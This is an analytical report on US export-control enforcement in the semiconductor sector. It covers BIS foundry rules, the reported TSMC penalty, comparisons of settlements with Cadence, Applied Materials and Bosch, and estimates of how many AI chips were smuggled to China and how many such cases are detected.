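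If only a quarter of breaches lead to the fine, the expected fine on an order from a front falls to $250 million, which is less than the profit. A foundry that considered only money would then be better off not asking, because an honest answer might lose it a profitable sale. Deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowing them, but BIS would have to infer the avoidance from the foundry's conduct. Weak enforcement therefore encourages a foundry to stay ignorant as well as to cheat. There is no evidence that TSMC made this calculation.

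### New checks for foundries

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to make it harder for companies to claim ignorance. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips. Under this foundry due-diligence rule, they must presume that a logic chip made with 16- or 14-nanometre or more advanced technology is a controlled accelerator. They need a licence to export it unless they can rebut the presumption or an exception applies.

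Exports become easier if BIS has vetted the company that designed the chip. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a designer that has applied to become "approved" can count as "authorized" for 180 days while it waits, but orders from authorized designers involve extra checks and quarterly reports. The law firm also notes that the worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips exempts some chips not meant for data centres, so without the presumption a designer could escape the requirement by describing a data-centre chip as something else.

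It soon became unclear whether BIS was enforcing the rule. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in another Biden-era measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that measure. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that BIS never formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which left companies confused about what still applied. A foundry could argue that BIS had suspended the worldwide requirement, so the foundry could send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China without the new checks.

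On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China and their foreign subsidiaries still needed licences. This left open what a foundry had to do about a front company that hid its Chinese connection. In June, two senators, one from each party, asked for tighter rules on foundries that served foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026).

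In July Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had not confirmed that the agency was enforcing the worldwide requirement. In an August letter, Moolenaar asked Kessler to state that the foundry rule remained in effect.

The rule was probably in force throughout. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended designers' deadline for seeking approval to 31 December, which it would have had little reason to do if it had abandoned the rule. Moolenaar also wrote that, to his knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule from the start. He was worried about what they might do, or later argue in their defence, if BIS left the text unclear.

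In November, BIS issued the rule that made the presumption harder to rebut. TSMC could previously decide that some Chinese designs fell outside the controls by checking their computing power and other technical features, but it can no longer do this for the affected customers. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, adds that foundries can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to establish a chip's performance.

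TSMC reportedly reacted at once, telling staff to halt the affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Those customers can generally still order older 28- and 40-nanometre chips if the chips do not use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, two technologies common in accelerators. TSMC also told staff to look more closely at owners, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders from intermediaries in Taiwan, Europe and the United States. The account comes from two unnamed people, and TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules.

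Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had kept access to TSMC's seven-nanometre technology until 19 November 2026, two years after the order to TSMC. Reuters could not verify how TSMC made the designers' chips, which may have been legal under the checks then in force.

The new approach should also make penalties easier to impose. In the Sophgo case, BIS may have to argue about what TSMC could have inferred from a design. Under the new rule, an advanced chip for an unapproved Chinese designer usually needs a licence, so BIS could prove most of a violation from shipping records and the list of approved companies. That list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek but no company from mainland China. However, the presumption also covers harmless products, and Morales reports that it threatens supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars.

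### Held back or merely slow

The United States depends on TSMC too heavily to make a full trading ban credible. TSMC manufactures the leading AI chips, which Nvidia designs, as well as Apple's processors. If a denial order stopped production for 89 days, the length of ZTE's ban, TSMC would lose about $30 billion of output at 2025 prices, and much of the harm would fall on American companies waiting for chips. The government withdrew the ZTE ban even though far less was at stake for the American economy.

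A narrower restriction is feasible. The November 2024 order cut TSMC off from some Chinese business without interrupting supplies to American customers. TSMC lost whatever it would have earned from the orders it had to refuse, but the order was not a punishment for the earlier sales.

Dependence is a much weaker explanation for the lack of a fine, because TSMC could pay $1 billion and go on making the same number of chips. Any reluctance to fine the company is more likely to be political. In March 2025, a month before the Reuters story, TSMC announced at the White House that it would invest another $100 billion in American factories. The Commerce Department, which would impose the fine, had already agreed to give TSMC's Arizona subsidiary up to $6.6 billion in direct funding. The department also grants the annual licence that lets TSMC's plant in Nanjing receive American equipment.

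Trade talks gave the administration another reason to avoid a quarrel. Trump had announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods, excluding chips, just before the possible penalty became public. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to reduce the general rate to at most 15% and to give Taiwanese firms that invest in the United States better treatment on chip tariffs. A Supreme Court ruling the next month removed the legal basis for the original tariffs, and the details of the chip arrangement remained unclear. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plans to exempt companies that commit to American manufacturing.

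Lutnick's Commerce Department therefore wants much more from TSMC than compliance. That could lead it to drop the case quietly or reduce the fine. It could also lead it to keep the case open and use the threat of a $1 billion penalty as leverage. Both theories fit the public facts, but no direct evidence supports either.

The administration has generally been willing to fine companies. Lutnick promised a "dramatic increase in enforcement and fines" in March 2025, and Kessler had told senators a month earlier that reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were a huge concern. In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) claimed in a joint statement that export-control penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but they did not mention TSMC. If officials are as willing to punish as they claim, their silence about such a prominent case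 is a little harder to attribute to a lack of will or resources.

But 26 months is not unusually long for a case of this kind. BIS fined Seagate 31 months after the company publicly announced that it would keep selling, even though the customer and the product were both known. ZTE settled five years after Reuters exposed its sales to Iran. At ZTE's pace, TSMC would settle in late 2029. BIS may have to trace nearly three million dies through companies in several countries, and it has little power to make Sophgo or Huawei hand over records. TSMC also has good reason to contest what it should have known.

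Slowness is therefore enough to explain why TSMC has not been penalized so far, and the political explanation remains a suspicion. That suspicion would become more convincing if the case were still open in 2030, or if BIS settled for a penalty equal to a small fraction of the sales without finding that TSMC had been thoroughly deceived.

A penalty deters less the later it comes, whatever the reason for the delay. Moolenaar dated the sales to 2023 and 2024, so the start of 2024 is a reasonable midpoint. If TSMC discounts future money at 10% a year, a $1 billion fine paid at the start of 2027 would have been worth about $751 million at the time of the sales, and the break-even probability would be 37% instead of 28%. If TSMC paid at the start of 2029, the break-even probability would be 45%.

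## What other chip-sector settlements add: penalties compared with sales

The $1 billion penalty reported for TSMC would probably be twice the value of the dies, the legal maximum for a large sale. BIS has fined the design-software firm Cadence and the equipment maker Applied Materials about twice the value of the sales involved. Two German companies, Exyte and Bosch, settled for about half the value of theirs. All four settlements became public between July 2025 and June 2026, and Bosch's appears to be the latest large one in the sector.

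### Two fines at the ceiling

Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, supplied about $45.3 million of these products to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university was on the Entity List and bought under the name Central South CAD Center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* records a fine of $95.3 million for 61 violations, 57 of which were charges that require knowledge. The fine is 2.1 times the sales, slightly above 2 because of the fixed sum for small transactions.

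Cadence also pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received three years' probation. BIS suspended half of its fine until Cadence paid the criminal penalty, so adding the two penalties in full would overstate the cost. The Justice Department put the combined total at more than $140 million, about 3.1 times the sales.

Even that may be less severe than it looks, because software costs very little to copy. If Cadence kept 90% of the price as profit, it gained about $41 million, and the break-even probability is 29% for the combined penalty and 43% for BIS's fine alone.

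Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, had sold to the Chinese foundry SMIC since 2000. On 25 September 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the company by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain equipment. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Applied Materials applied for licences but did not wait for them. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company had built its ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon, at a plant in Massachusetts. It now built SMIC's machines only partly there, then shipped them with the remaining parts to South Korea, where it finished and tested them before sending them to China. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

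Applied Materials' trade staff believed that enough work in Korea would turn the machines into foreign products outside US control. They took this idea from customs law, where a "substantial transformation" can change a product's country of origin. BIS replied that the test is not in the export regulations and that nearly all the parts had come from Massachusetts. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the regulations do not define "U.S. origin" and that companies widely used the customs test.

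Applied Materials therefore had an excuse much like Seagate's, but it paid $252.5 million, twice BIS's $126.25 million valuation of the equipment. That valuation includes two machines, at $3.9 million each, that the company tried to send but did not.

At a gross margin of about 46%, roughly what Applied Materials earned in 2022, the machines it delivered would have earned $54 million in gross profit, so the break-even probability is 22%. But the company also expected to lose more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. If that figure is mostly revenue, the gross profit on it would be around $460 million a year, and the fine would equal less than seven months' worth. Much of the other business was lawful, and nobody can say how much of it would have been lost without the implanters. Still, a fine based on the value of the unlawful sale can fail to account for what may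 be the main reason for making it, keeping a customer.

### Two settlements at about half the sales

Exyte designs and builds chip factories. Its Chinese subsidiary arranged for local suppliers to deliver 884 items, mostly flowmeters and pressure transmitters, to a SMIC subsidiary in Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* values the items at $2.85 million and imposes a fine of $1.5 million. Exyte's staff knew who the customer was but did not realise that American rules could cover a delivery between two companies inside China. Exyte investigated and reported the violations itself.

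Bosch, the German engineering group, broke the same Huawei rule as Seagate by selling Huawei $72.4 million of sensors and automotive software between September 2020 and September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) traces most of these sales to an August 2020 email that managers relied on for four years. In it, a compliance employee confused two rules and told them that the sensors were unaffected.

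Bosch's managers had several chances to find the mistake. A supplier warned the sensor business in September 2020 that its products might need a licence, and repeated the warning after receiving an inaccurate reply. In June 2023 a prospective supplier said Bosch could not sell Huawei anything containing the supplier's chips without authorisation, and cited the $300 million fine on Seagate to explain its caution. The managing director of the sensor business concluded that this supplier was unsuitable, and sales to Huawei continued for another 15 months. The managers evidently knew about Seagate's fine, but it did not deter them because they thought the rule did not apply to them.

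Bosch eventually reported itself, and the government did not prosecute. The Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* gives Bosch's pre-tax profit on the sales as $11.4 million, a figure most settlements omit. Bosch had to give up that profit and pay BIS a $36.2 million fine, but each agency credited money owed to the other. Compliance Podcast Network's *The Bosch Declination* puts the Justice Department's credit at $7.8 million. The remaining $3.6 million counted towards the BIS fine, so Bosch's total cost was $36.2 million.

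The fine was 3.2 times the profit, which gives a break-even probability of 32%. If the agencies had also taken the profit, the probability would have been 24%. Accounting for the delay in payment raises the 32% to 45%, because the fine was worth about $25 million when discounted at 10% a year to the middle of the sales period.

### The settlements side by side

The table compares these penalties with the 2017 ZTE settlement and the Seagate fine. The revenue figures cover 2016 for ZTE, the year to June 2023 for Seagate, 2024 for Cadence and Bosch, and fiscal 2022 for Applied Materials.

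| Company | Transaction value | Penalty | Penalty ratio | Penalty as share of annual revenue | Years from first violation to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE (2017) | about $485 million | $892 million | 1.8 | 6% | 7 |
| Seagate | $1,105 million | $300 million | 0.27 | 4% | 2.7 |
| Cadence, BIS only | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 | 2% | about 10 |
| Cadence, all agencies | $45.3 million | over $140 million | 3.1 | 3% | about 10 |
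| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.53 | not in the order | 4.8 |
| Applied Materials | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | 1% | 5.3 |
| Bosch | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 0.50 | 0.04% | 5.8 |

ZTE's row is the least comparable because its penalty includes criminal and Treasury payments and its transaction value is a rough total for the Iranian contracts. Cadence's ten years start in February 2015, when the Justice Department says the conspiracy began.

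As in TSMC's case, a penalty's share of revenue is a poor guide to whether it deters violations. Bosch's penalty was a tiny fraction of its revenue but three times its profit on the sales at issue. Revenue is more useful for judging whether a company can pay.

The ratio of penalty to sales varies much more in smaller cases. In November 2024 GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, paid $500,000 for sending $17.1 million of wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List, a ratio of 0.03. Two months later, Haas Automation, a machine-tool maker, agreed to a $1.5 million fine over $29,254 of parts, a ratio of 51. Haas's ratio could be so high because the law allows a fixed sum for each violation, even when the goods are worth little. With 42 violations, Haas faced a maximum of more than $15 million and paid about a tenth of that.

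### How BIS arrives at a figure

BIS follows published penalty guidelines, a supplement to its rules on administrative proceedings. The base penalty depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company reported itself before the government found out. In deciding whether a case is egregious, BIS gives most weight to whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, whether managers knew what was happening, and how much the violation harmed the purpose of the controls. The levels below have applied since September 2024; the ratio for a large sale is in brackets.

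| | Company reported itself | BIS learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value (0.5) | Up to the transaction value (1) |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum (1) | Up to the legal maximum (2) |

BIS then adjusts the base penalty. It may reduce the amount if the company cooperated, fixed its compliance programme or would probably have received a licence. It may also count a weak compliance programme or past violations against the company. Finally, BIS may suspend some or all of the penalty.

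Several fines match the levels in the table to the dollar. In 2025, Andritz, an engineering firm that sent parts to Russia, paid half the value of the sales at issue, and Bosch did the same a year later. Unicat, which sold catalysts to Iran, paid the full value, and Applied Materials paid double.

BIS fined Applied Materials the legal maximum, so it must have treated the case as egregious and given no reduction. The order mentions no self-disclosure. BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the law, but the company had also received a personal warning and then redesigned its production for one restricted customer. A lawyer interviewed by Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, thought BIS was signalling that it would seek a high penalty wherever it saw "no real mitigation". He added that BIS seemed to think large companies ignore small fines.

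Applied Materials settled for the maximum penalty, but BIS could have added to the 56 charges if the company had fought the case. The company also kept its access to licences. BIS suspended a three-year denial order, which it can activate if the company misses its payment or either of two internal audits.

The cap also limited BIS's ability to fine Cadence more heavily than Applied Materials. Cadence supplied a military university that was buying under another name, and it pleaded guilty to a crime. Yet the two companies' BIS fines are almost the same multiple of their sales. Cadence's punishment was noticeably harsher only because of the criminal penalty.

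Bosch's fine is the amount the guidelines allow for a self-reported case that is not egregious. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* says BIS gave Bosch credit for stopping the sales as soon as it identified the problem, reporting it in time, cooperating fully and spending heavily on improvements. BIS could have reached the same figure by calling the case egregious because of the ignored warnings, starting at the full value of the sales and halving it for cooperation. Exyte's fine is $75,000 above half its sales, and the order does not explain the difference.

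Seagate settled under an older version of the guidelines, which capped the base penalty in non-egregious cases at $250,000 per violation, or $107 million for Seagate's 429 violations. The $300 million fine therefore suggests that BIS considered the case egregious and then reduced the penalty by 86% from the legal maximum. Applied Materials got no such reduction three years later, under a different administration, although both companies had misread the rules and continued after a warning.

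The guidelines are even less help in predicting a low fine, because each base penalty is only an upper limit. GlobalFoundries and Exyte both reported their own violations, yet Exyte paid 18 times as much relative to its sales. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke counts both among the few companies that BIS fined despite self-disclosure.

If BIS suspends a penalty, the company may pay nothing, even when the penalty is large. Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian company, sold brushes used in chipmaking to two SMIC companies. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) gives sales of $400,088 and a penalty of $1.7 million, or 4.2 times the sales. But Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) explains that BIS suspended the whole penalty for a year because Coastal could not afford it.

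### When it pays to confess

The guidelines also affect a company's decision whether to report a violation it has discovered. Suppose the sales were worth $70 million and BIS would not consider the case egregious. Reporting the violation would cost up to $35 million, and not reporting it would cost up to $70 million if BIS found out. A company that considers only the fine should report if it thinks BIS is more than 50% likely to find out.

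If hiding the violation would lead BIS to call it egregious, the penalty after discovery could rise to $140 million, and reporting becomes worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 25%. The possibility of avoiding prosecution lowers that threshold further. But a company confident that it won't be caught has little financial reason to confess, so the discount's effect depends on how well the government can find violations without help.

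The discount also creates the risk Admati and colleagues describe, that companies will plan to profit first and confess later. A fine of half the sales may be less than the profit if margins are above 50%. Margins on Cadence's products probably exceed that, and TSMC's average gross margin did in 2024. BIS can prevent this by treating a planned violation as egregious, but it would have to recognise that the violation was planned.

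### The eighteen-fold rise

The breakdown in the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report shows that two cases account for most of the increase in penalties from 2024 to 2025. Officials say enforcement has become far tougher. In July 2026 Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that penalties had risen more than 18-fold, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. These rounded totals give a ratio of about 20.

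| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 without the two largest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalties | 10 | 108 | 13 |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | 6 | 216 | 62 |
| Total | 16 | 324 | 75 |

Cadence accounts for $174 million, or 54%, of the 2025 total, counting the BIS fine and the $78.5 million criminal fine in the report. In the other case, over helicopter parts sent to the Philippines, a company and an individual together owed $75 million. The charges were for offences such as aircraft fraud and money laundering, not for breaking export controls. Without these two cases, the total still rose almost fivefold, but administrative penalties rose only from $10 million to about $13 million.

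The total also includes all of Cadence's BIS fine, although BIS had suspended half of it until Cadence paid the criminal penalty. The figure may also be for the wrong year. The report gives $108 million for calendar 2025, but the ten fines listed for fiscal 2025 add up to the same amount, and four of them, worth $4.4 million, date from November and December 2024. The two years' totals may instead happen to round to the same number.

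The choice of 2024 as the starting point matters more. Seagate's $300 million fine came in 2023, also under the Biden administration, and it alone was almost as large as the 2025 total. A comparison with 2023 would therefore show little or no increase.

One large case also distorts the 2026 total. Kessler said that BIS had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in 2025, but the Applied Materials fine alone was more than twice the 2025 total. Indictments, which are less sensitive to one big case, rose by 45%, from 112 to 162. Enforcement probably did become tougher, but by much less than penalties rose.

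### Raising the ceiling

Peters (2026), BIS's head of enforcement, told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the current maximum penalty was "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared the fixed sum of about $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million per violation allowed under the law on arms exports. The difference matters mainly for small shipments, because the alternative maximum of twice the sale's value already exceeds $1.2 million for any sale above $600,000.

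New Kerala's *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that Peters made a more significant suggestion at the hearing, that the maximum could start at four times the value of the transaction or be dramatically higher. At four times, the break-even probability for a company with a 50% margin would fall from 25% to 12.5%. The maximum for Applied Materials would have been $505 million, slightly more than a year's gross profit on all its SMIC business by the estimate above.

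Peters also cautioned against discouraging companies from reporting themselves. In an egregious case, a fourfold maximum would raise the base penalty for a company that confesses from the value of its sales to twice that value. The penalty for a company caught after staying silent would also double, so the chance of discovery at which confessing becomes worthwhile would not change for a company that cared only about the average outcome. But a company that could not survive the larger fine for confessing might stay silent and hope to avoid discovery.

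The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 on 22 April 2026 to approve a bill that would increase civil penalties under the 2018 Act (Congress Docket, *H.R. 5853*, 2025). The bill then still had to pass the full House and the Senate. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, had urged the committee to approve it along with 14 other export-control bills.

Under the present guidelines, a higher ceiling would raise the base penalty only where BIS calls the conduct egregious, because the base penalty in other cases depends on the transaction value. Exyte and Bosch might have paid the same amounts. A higher ceiling also would not help much with companies that do not know the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* warns that government training and outreach have slowed as fines have risen.

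### The cases that never become settlements

A settlement is a bargain, so its ratio of penalty to sales reflects more than the seriousness of the violation. The two sides may negotiate which shipments to charge and how to value them, and the public order rarely records what each gave up. In a memo on BIS policy, described by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, Axelrod wrote that a company should admit its conduct in return for the reduced penalty that a settlement provides.

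The cases are also too few to support a reliable average. BIS fined only ten companies for export violations in fiscal 2025, and one of them accounted for 88% of the total fines. Most of the chip-sector cases involve two customers, Huawei and SMIC. None of the settled cases in the table involves a foundry making accelerators, and GlobalFoundries, the one foundry among the smaller cases, paid very little.

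The published cases also differ from the ones BIS closes quietly. Axelrod's memo said BIS would settle some moderately serious cases without a fine. It also said BIS would answer most self-disclosures, which concern minor or technical breaches, with a warning letter or no action. Suppose companies commit ten violations of equal value and BIS discovers five. It closes three with warnings and fines the other two companies 0.5 and 2 times their sales. The published fines would average 1.25 times sales, but the average across all ten violations would be 0.25 times sales.

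Companies that obeyed the law because they feared a fine do not appear in these records either. The settlements would not show it if the threat of a penalty of twice the value of the sales had stopped 50 other companies from supplying SMIC.

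## How often violations are caught and penalties imposed

Published settlements do not show how many violators were never discovered, or were discovered but faced no action. The best evidence comes from AI chip smuggling, because researchers have estimated how many smuggled chips reached China, and that estimate can be compared with the known cases.

### How many chips reached China

The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, which puts the AI chips diverted to China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes data centres abroad that Chinese customers use remotely, which is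 generally legal.

Epoch AI estimated the trade in banned chips in two ways. First, it listed the shipments that prosecutors or journalists said had been diverted, discounted them because some allegations were doubtful, and scaled the result up to account for undiscovered cases. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers of banned chips in China by the volume each was likely to handle, and added an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers. This gave 700,000. Epoch AI then blended the two estimates, with more weight on the first. The result is still closer to the second because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging them raises the median.

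Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist wrote one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Zakaria wrote the other for ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology.

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | Sellers in China and their volumes |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS's 2024 figure, projected forward |
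| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Diverted shipments and sellers in China |

The table uses the ranges that Epoch AI reports. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives its own range more loosely, as 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The three estimates agree partly because they share the same material. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method and some of its numbers for the Chinese market. Much of that material comes from journalists' conversations with sellers, who may exaggerate. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That is surprisingly large compared with an estimate of 140,000 chips for the whole year. Either sellers overstated their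 stock or more chips were arriving than CNAS thought. CNAS calls the listings data patchy and likely unreliable.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The two largest cases in Epoch AI's list work out at about $16,700 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to roughly 190,000 H100-equivalents passing through Malaysia alone. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap this wide makes the very lowest estimates harder to believe.

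### The share that comes to light

The cases on Epoch AI's list add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 43% of its middle estimate. That figure overstates the detection rate, because the list mixes criminal charges with press reports and some of the chips may never have reached China. The second-largest entry is the difference between the number of chips that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, imported and the number Nvidia could account for at Megaspeed's sites.

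The table shows how the rate changes with stricter definitions of a known case. The discounted figure uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the two largest cases and applies its 80% allowance for accuracy to the whole list. The last row counts only the servers that prosecutors explicitly say reached China in the largest case, worth $510 million out of $2.5 billion.

| What counts as caught | H100-equivalents | Share of 290,000 | Share of 660,000 | Share of 1.6 million |
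|---|---|---|---|---|
| All charged or reported cases | 282,000 | 97% | 43% | 18% |
| The same cases, discounted | about 150,000 | 52% | 23% | 9% |
| US prosecutions | about 145,000 | 50% | 22% | 9% |
| US prosecutions, confirmed arrivals only | about 32,000 | 11% | 5% | 2% |

A detection rate of about a quarter is a reasonable guess, but a tenth or a half would also fit the evidence. Epoch AI's own figure agrees with this guess partly because Epoch assumed a median detection rate of 25% when it scaled up the known cases. It based that assumption on detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and about a third for corporate fraud. The estimate from Chinese sellers does not depend on that assumption. The discounted cases are 22% of that estimate's median of 700,000, with a range of 7% to 67%.

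These are shares of chips, and the chance of catching any one smuggler may differ. Two cases account for almost 90% of the chips on the list, and the other ten total less than 30,000 H100-equivalents. If no other very large operation remains hidden, those ten cases represent only about 7% of the chips smuggled outside the two big cases. Large operations therefore seem much more likely to be found than small ones, and a single discovery can greatly change the overall share caught.

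The public record also lags behind what the government knows. Epoch AI notes that in the largest case, the indictment became public long after BIS put a hold on shipments. Some chips that seem undetected may therefore already be under confidential investigation. Detection also often comes too late to stop the shipment. Catching a repeat offender can help prosecutors by revealing years of earlier sales, but it does not recover the chips.

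### A small agency for a large trade

At $16,700 each, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be worth about $11 billion. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025, so its total spending over the two years, including on licensing, was less than 4% of that. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) draws a similar contrast between the trade and the agency that polices it.

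In 2024 BIS had fewer than 200 criminal investigators to cover all controlled products, and about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered Southeast Asia. For 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise the agency's budget by more than half, with much of the increase for enforcement.

More agents would probably raise both probabilities, because an understaffed agency finds fewer violations and takes longer to finish its cases. New rules can also help with detection. In November 2026, BIS added a licence requirement for five countries where, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Through licence applications, BIS learns of sales before the chips leave, so investigators don't have to reconstruct them afterwards. But neither staff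 nor licences will raise the chance of punishment much if senior officials block cases, which is the central allegation in the Megaspeed affair.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 to late 2025, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have gone to China, or there might be an innocent explanation, so Epoch AI puts the number diverted between zero and 50,000.

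According to a timeline that the Departments of Commerce and Justice published on 16 November 2026, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

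Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces much of a New York Times report that gives a less orderly account of that last step. Commerce's investigators had been working for months when their inquiry suddenly stopped in late 2025. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had emailed them for information about the inquiry and said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Companies do talk to agents about cases that involve them, but these agents were alarmed that Teter had used their superior's name. Some thought that Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke government procedure and might have tainted the case.

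The departments do not mention the email or give a date for the transfer, but the two accounts are compatible. The newspaper's sources said officials moved the case to protect it from any suggestion of improper influence. By that account, the transfer allowed the investigation to continue. It also required a new team to take over an inquiry that was already at least a year old.

The government noticed Megaspeed early and without a tip from the press, so the case is a success for detection. It provides much less evidence about punishment, because in mid-November 2026, about two years after the inquiry began and 17 months after the site visit, the departments had announced no charges against the company and were still referring to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Complex cases do take this long, as Seagate's and ZTE's did. Megaspeed's most immediate loss was access to Nvidia's products,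 which Nvidia cut off within about a month of the request for records.

### Seventeen defendants

In the same statement, the departments said they had charged a total of 17 defendants across six separate investigations of semiconductor smuggling during the current Trump administration.

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds systems around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the company, including one of its co-founders, with smuggling servers, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Epoch AI counts $2.5 billion of servers in this case, and they account for half of the computing power on its list.

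Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, describes four cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026, in which eleven people were charged and two pleaded guilty. The $974 million total is less than the Super Micro case alone appears to involve, and may include only the $510 million of servers from that case that prosecutors say reached China.

Charges don't always lead to a penalty. Only two of the eleven defendants have entered pleas, though that number may rise because most of the cases are recent. In all four cases, the chips were bought legally from US suppliers and diverted later. The defendants are mostly people further down the supply chain, for whom prison is a bigger threat than a fine, so the cases are weak evidence of how readily the government would punish a manufacturer. The cases also don't cover resellers in China, because selling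 these chips is legal there. A reseller who never leaves China has almost no chance of facing an American penalty, even if the sales are public knowledge.

### Whether officials blocked cases

On 3 December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* alleged that dozens of Commerce investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China came virtually to a halt in 2025, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). "Cases died inside Commerce," said one former official. Investigators reportedly grew so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

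Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). The departments had defended their record in November, citing the 17 defendants and the rise in penalties. The penalties are weak evidence in this dispute, because none of the chip-sector fines described earlier was for smuggling accelerators.

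The 17 defendants are better evidence, but they do not contradict the allegation, because criminal charges come from the Justice Department. If Commerce's investigators took their cases to the FBI because their own department would not pursue them, there could be a respectable number of prosecutions even while work at Commerce stalled. The departments could answer the allegation more directly by publishing how many investigations BIS opened, closed and referred in 2025, and why.

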